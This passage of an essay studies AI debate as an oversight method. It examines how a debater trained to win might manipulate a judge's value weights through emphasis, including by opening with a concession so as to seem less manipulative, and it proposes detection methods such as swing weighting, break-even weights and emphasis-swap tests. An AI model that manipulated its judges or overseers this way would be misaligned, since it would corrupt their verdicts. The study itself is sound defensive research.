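The same training could teach a model to persuade judges about facts and to manipulate them about how to weigh their values. On a question of fact, an argument that reveals no good reason is likely to lose, because the opponent can refute it. Training would then favour good arguments partly because they are good, even though nobody rewarded honesty directly. On a question of weights, repeating the words "open space" can win whether or not it reveals a good reason, and the opponent has nothing to refute. Nobody has yet trained debaters to test this prediction.

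Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, arguing that most could not understand even causes. That argument is weaker now that language models routinely explain causes and give reasons. A debater trained only to win is probably able to reveal reasons, but it may have no incentive to do so.

The developer could also be responsible, because people can use a technology manipulatively whether or not it is itself an agent. Developers who set up debates hoping that the winning speeches will reveal reasons are not indifferent to reasons. They would become indifferent if they learned that emphasis alone was winning debates and kept rewarding it.

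The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard for democratic persuasion: speakers may not appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. A debater with an assigned side will often break that rule, and so will a defence lawyer. Courts tolerate this from lawyers because nobody relies on their sincerity. A debate can also do without sincerity when the judge can check the arguments, but emphasis is the hardest thing for the judge to check.

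### When audiences feel manipulated

Instead of settling the definition, researchers could take the more practical approach of asking judges whether they felt manipulated. De Vries, Terwel and Ellemers (2016), in *Perceptions of manipulation and judgments of illegitimacy*, studied how people react to emphasis in news about carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide from power plants and industry and burying it underground). De Vries (2014), in *Pitfalls in the communication about CO2 capture and storage*, reports the experiments in detail.

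In the first, 120 Leiden students read one of five articles, supposedly from the Dutch national news agency. The benefit was that the technology helps to combat global warming, and the risk was that leaking gas could make groundwater acidic. The students then rated how manipulative the article seemed, from 1 to 7, and how favourably they viewed the technology, from 1 to 9:

| Article | Perceived manipulation | Attitude |
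|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | 5.15 | 6.25 |
| Both, stressing the benefit | 5.10 | 5.57 |
| Both, with equal weight | 3.83 | 5.57 |
| Both, stressing the risk | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Risk only | 4.93 | 4.94 |

All four slanted articles seemed more manipulative than the balanced one. The articles that included both points but stressed one seemed about as manipulative as those that left one out.

How manipulative readers found an article was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. One article covered both the benefit and the risk but stressed the benefit. Its readers rated it 1.27 points more manipulative than a separate group rated the balanced article, yet the two groups had the same average attitude. Attitudes differed significantly only between readers of the benefit-only article and readers of the one that covered both but stressed the risk. With 24 people per group, the experiment could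 have missed smaller differences.

"Manipulation" is also a rather strong word for what the researchers measured. They asked readers whether the article withheld information, told only one side, was biased, and was partial. A fair opening speech in a debate would score highly on most of these. The ratings show that readers notice emphasis, which supports the claim that emphasis is open to view, but they don't show that readers think somebody has interfered with their reasoning.

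The second experiment, with 139 students, compared articles from a news agency with the same articles from an oil and gas company that invests in the technology. Emphasis on the benefit made the article seem more manipulative whichever source it came from, but made it seem less legitimate only when it came from the news agency. On a nine-point scale of legitimacy, the news agency's slanted article averaged 5.50 and its balanced ones about 6.8. The company's averaged 5.70 and about 6.1, which was not a significant difference. De Vries's explanation is that people expect news agencies to inform them and companies to promote their own interests.

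An AI debater with a side to defend is more like the oil company. Judges would probably notice its emphasis and regard it as fair, so a lack of complaints would not show that their weights had stayed the same. Complaints could also be misleading. Some readers saw a balanced article, with either the benefit or the risk first. When the source was the news agency, ratings of manipulation averaged 3.75 with the benefit first and 2.71 with the risk first. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it almost disappeared when the source was the company. If it is real, a debater could seem less manipulative just by opening with a point for the other side.

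## Ways to detect and limit reweighting in a debate

Judges' complaints are a poor guide to whether a debater has changed the weights judges give their values. Developers therefore need to measure those weights, or at least find out how much the verdict depends on them. Decision analysts, who help governments and companies choose between options with conflicting aims, have worked on both problems for decades. Developers could borrow their methods, though asking people for their weights can itself change the answer.

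### Recording the weights before and after

If an interviewer asks the judge how important open space and housing costs are, once before the debate and once after it, the answers will probably be closer to the judge's standing weights than to its case weights. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against this kind of question and gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, note that people who give weights without considering how far the options differ may be expressing general attitudes instead of trade-offs.

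The guidance recommends swing weighting, which asks about the difference between the worst and best outcomes on each value. For the growth limit, it could go like this:

1. The interviewer describes a town with the worst outcome on both values, where builders have covered the fields and homes are expensive.
2. The judge picks the improvement they would make first, either saving the fields or making homes cheaper. That improvement scores 100.
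3. The judge rates the other improvement against it, so one that matters half as much scores 50.
4. The interviewer divides each rating by the size of the improvement and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Analysts usually skip the division because they have already put every value on a scale from 0 to 100. Here the limit changes open space by 2 points and housing costs by 3, so a judge with equal weights should rate housing costs at 100 and open space at about 67. Dividing 100 by 3 and 67 by 2 gives about 33 for each, so each value has a weight of 0.5.

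With two options and two values, answering this question means choosing between the options. A judge who would rather have cheaper homes than the fields has already decided against the limit, and may stick to that answer out of consistency. The interviewer can avoid this by using a range of outcomes from many towns, but must then use the same range both times. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their ratings too little when the range changes. If the second interview used an improvement of 4 points in open space instead of 2, the judge should rate the fields at 100 and cheaper homes at 75. If the judge rates them equally, the calculated weight on open space falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, although the judge's values have not changed.

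The method for eliciting the judge's weights also has to stay the same. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) compared swing weighting with another method among students choosing a mode of transport. The two methods start from different points and showed different degrees of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one considers.

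Some judges will change their answers even without a debate. A control group that answers twice and hears nothing in between would show how much answers change on their own. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) reports that people repeat rankings more reliably than ratings, so it helps to have the judge rank the improvements before rating them. Researchers should also compare each judge with their own earlier answers, because *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) showed that weights averaged across a large group become more nearly equal and do not describe the individuals in it.

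The British guidance allows at least half a day, with a trained facilitator, for all but the simplest group sessions. Interviewing one judge about two values would take much less time, and questioning an AI judge costs very little. However, the record would help a debater, so developers should keep it from both sides. A debater who knew that the judge started at 0.58 would know that a small shift was enough.

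### How the question changes the answer

The interviewer also has to decide which values to list, and the list is itself a frame because dividing a value into parts raises its total weight. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found it with several weighting techniques. They attributed it to details making an objective more salient and easier to bring to mind, which is the accessibility account of framing.

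Another explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose a judge's real weights are 0.5 for open space and 0.5 for housing costs, and the interviewer divides open space into views, walks and wildlife. The judge starts with 0.25 for each of the four items and moves only halfway towards the real weights. Each part of open space ends at about 0.21 and housing costs at 0.375. Open space now totals 0.625, enough for the judge to support the growth limit before either debater speaks.

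*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* supports this explanation with data from employees of an electric utility. It also offers a model that estimates what their weights would have been without the bias. The correction requires two sets of weights from each person, which makes the interview longer.

Warning judges about reweighting may not prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tried instruction and training in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the splitting bias, but nearly all of the local residents showed it. That is discouraging for debates about a town, where residents' values matter most. Marttunen and colleagues describe a simpler precaution, hiding the parts of each value until people have weighted the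 main values. But a judge may then underrate open space because they haven't thought about what it includes.

If both interviews use the same undivided values, the splitting bias should mostly cancel out when their results are compared. But the comparison shows only that the weight on open space moved from 0.5 to 0.65, not whether the judge changed it because of a good argument or because of hearing the same sentence ten times.

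### Reporting the break-even weight

Developers can also publish the weight at which the verdict would change. When an option helps one value and harms another, the calculation is short:

break-even weight on the value it helps = size of harm ÷ (size of benefit + size of harm)

For the growth limit this is 3 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.6. The verdict could then read, "The judge supports the limit, but this holds only for someone who gives open space at least 60% of the weight." A reader who would give it 40% can see that they should disagree, without working out what the judge's weights were or who influenced them.

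The break-even weight also helps to separate facts from emphasis. It depends only on the scores, so a debater who repeats what the judge already knows about the fields leaves it at 0.6. A debater who convinces the judge that housing costs would rise by half as much lowers it to 0.43:

| Score for housing costs | Break-even weight on open space | Verdict at a weight of 0.50 | Verdict at a weight of 0.65 |
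|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.43 | Support | Support |
| −3 | 0.60 | Oppose | Support |
| −4 | 0.67 | Oppose | Oppose |

The British guidance recommends a similar test for every ranking. In its worked example, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5 when one criterion has 50% of the weight. Raising that weight to 60% and lowering two others puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. If the weights shift gradually from the first set to the second, C overtakes A when the criterion's weight reaches about 59%. The guidance suggests that the group discuss the trade-off further or take both options forward.

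This calculation takes almost no effort, and its support comes from arithmetic, not from experiments with readers. Its main weakness is that the scores may be wrong. If housing costs could plausibly score anywhere from −2 to −4, the break-even weight could range from 50% to 67%, and printing "60%" suggests more precision than the judge has. With more than two values, there is no single break-even point unless the report holds the balance between the other values fixed. The number is not useful to a reader who treats open space as an absolute constraint. The calculation also leaves out any value that the judge never scored.

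### Swapping the emphasis

A more direct test is to change the emphasis of the debate transcript and have it judged again. If the transcript has six paragraphs on open space and two on housing costs, an editor or a language model rewrites it with two on open space and six on housing costs, keeping every fact and argument. New judges read this version, since the original judge would remember the first one. If the verdict changes, the developers treat the original verdict as unsettled.

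Some flips will be noise. If a judge would support the limit in nine runs out of ten, two separate runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A developer therefore needs a third version that paraphrases the original without changing its emphasis. Suppose 14 out of 20 judges support the limit after the original, 13 after the paraphrase and 6 after the swap. The paraphrase made almost no difference, so the change in emphasis is the likely cause of the drop to 6.

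In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison like this on three small language models. They collected about 24,000 dilemmas in ethics, medicine, law and personal relationships, and had other models retell each one to draw attention to a different value without naming it. The retellings favored the option the tested model had originally rejected, and they changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while a plain paraphrase changed 18% to 22%. Counting every flip as an effect of framing would therefore have overestimated that effect considerably.

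Keeping the facts fixed was also difficult. An automated grader gave the value retellings an average of 4.4 out of 5 for preserving facts, where a 4 allows one minor detail to change. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that opens a debate. Someone who reads only the second description arguably misses a fact about the post.

Swap tests are expensive with human judges, because every version needs new people. If an unsettled verdict counts as a draw, a debater who expects to lose also has an incentive to make the verdict fragile, and may add emphasis to do so. A swap between open space and housing costs will not detect an error that both versions share, such as leaving out the town centre.

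### Letting judges compare notes

Besides comparing two groups of judges, developers could let them talk to each other. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this kind of conversation in "Framing and Deliberation" (2003). Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue with people who had read the same article, others discussed it in groups that included readers of both articles, and the rest did not discuss it. Which article people read affected their opinions if they discussed the issue with no one or only with readers of the same article, but not if they were in a mixed group.

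This suggests giving half of a panel the original transcript and the other half the swapped one before they confer. Adding judges who have all read the same transcript would probably help much less. But Druckman and Nelson's result does not show that people went back to their own weights, because the difference between groups would also vanish if everybody moved to the middle. AI panels may also behave differently, since copies of Claude Sonnet 4 readily gave way to a majority. Each judge should record a verdict before the discussion, so that developers can see which judges changed their minds.

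### Making AI judges harder to frame

A developer with an AI judge could try to make it less sensitive in the first place. Telling it to be objective may not work. Hwang and colleagues tried that instruction, and also their own method, VALIGN. The table shows how often the value retelling changed a decision:

| Model | Paraphrase only | Value retelling | Retelling with objectivity instruction | Retelling with VALIGN |
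|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 39.9% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.4% | 36.3% | 52.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 32.5% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the instruction amplifies framing. The instruction may instead have made the answers erratic, since two random choices between two options disagree half the time. With the instruction, the flip rate was close to 50% even for retellings that only made an option more vivid, which changed just 9% to 17% of decisions without the instruction. Asking the models to reason step by step also raised the overall flip rate.

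VALIGN has three parts. The first is a prompt for the model to step back from how the case is presented and let its core values guide it. For the second, the researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions, record the pattern of internal activity as it answers, and add that pattern when it judges a case. The third removes patterns associated with urgency and vividness. In Llama, the flip rate on value retellings rose from 12.8% to 23.7% without the prompt and to 28.7% without the added value pattern. Leaving out the third part made almost no difference to that rate.

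This work addresses emphasis framing, so it is relevant to a speech about open space, but the improvement was small in Mistral and the method requires access to the model's internals. The method also ties the judge to the model's own values, which may differ from those of the people the debate is for. A judge that ignored every speech would have a flip rate of zero, so developers should also check that the judge still responds to new facts and good arguments.

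*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tests a way to reduce the effect of positive and negative wording, such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A", on social bias in a model's answers. This difference in wording is closer to equivalency framing than to emphasis framing. The model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite wording, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. On BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, this reduced the gap in bias between the two wordings by 92% on average across eight models. The method takes four model calls per question instead of one.

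An AI judge could use the same procedure to check that it gives consistent answers to "Should the town adopt the limit?" and "Should the town keep its present rules?" This is harder to do for emphasis, because a speech about open space has no single opposite. The judge might think of housing costs and still forget the town centre. The judge also could not check its answers to a value question against known correct ones, as Lim and colleagues could with BBQ. In the BBQ questions they used, the model should say that it cannot tell, so they could confirm that the revised answers were better as well as more consistent.

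### Naming what neither debater raised

None of these measures reliably brings in a value that both debaters ignore. A person or a third model could read the transcript before the verdict and list the missing values. For the growth limit, the list might include the town centre, because building at the edge of town would draw customers away from its shops. Each debater could then reply briefly. In the three-value example, giving the town centre back its original share of the weight is enough to restore the judge's support for the limit.

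There is only indirect evidence that a list of omissions would improve the verdict in a debate. People underrate causes that a diagram leaves out, and the Government Analysis Function tells analysts to consult people with a wide range of perspectives and to appoint an independent reviewer for important decisions.

A long list could also do harm. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) describes equal weighting as a bias that is difficult to correct. If judges lean towards equal weights, adding eight minor considerations to two major ones would take a lot of weight away from the major ones. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of equal weighting in 61 real environmental and energy decisions, so the danger may be smaller in practice. But they did find signs that the structure of a list affects the weights, so its writer should not give the town centre one line and wildlife four.

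The person who chooses the missing values also has some power over the verdict. The judge can limit this power by writing down, before the debate, everything that seems relevant to the town's decision. The reviewer can then start with the items on that list that the debaters never mentioned. This takes only a few minutes, but it won't recover a value that the judge overlooked too.

### Leaving room for the judge to learn

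The main objection to recording weights is that developers might enforce them. A judge who gave open space 0.5 before the debate may learn during it that the town has built on a third of its fields, or realise that fields are not restored once houses are built on them. Holding the judge to 0.5 would ignore what they learned. It would also make little sense for someone like Vincent Sartori, who had no settled weights to record. Druckman's view that people mostly use frames competently gives this objection some support.

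The record need not bind anybody. The judge can move to 0.65 if they can point to a fact or argument in the transcript that justifies the change. "Meadows are harder to replace than I had realised" would count, while "open space came up a lot" would not. A stated reason also gives the opponent something to argue with, which a bare weight does not. They could answer, for example, that families who leave the town won't come back either.

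Unfortunately, people are good at finding reasons afterwards. In "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions. Many participants failed to notice and argued for the opposite of what they had said. A judge swayed by repetition could just as sincerely cite the argument about meadows as the reason, since it was also in the transcript.

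Developers can test the reason separately by giving fresh judges with similar starting weights the same briefing and the stated reason, once, without the rest of the speech. If those judges also move to about 0.65, the reason probably accounts for the change. If they stop at 0.55, the reason explains only part of the shift and leaves them below the break-even weight of 0.6, so the developers should treat the verdict as unsettled.

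The rule still favors the judge's starting weights, because the judge must give a reason for moving away from 0.5 but not for starting there. The starting weight may partly reflect recent news or how the interviewer divided up the values. A fairer rule would require the judge to defend both the starting weight and the new one, though some judges will find that they can't defend either.
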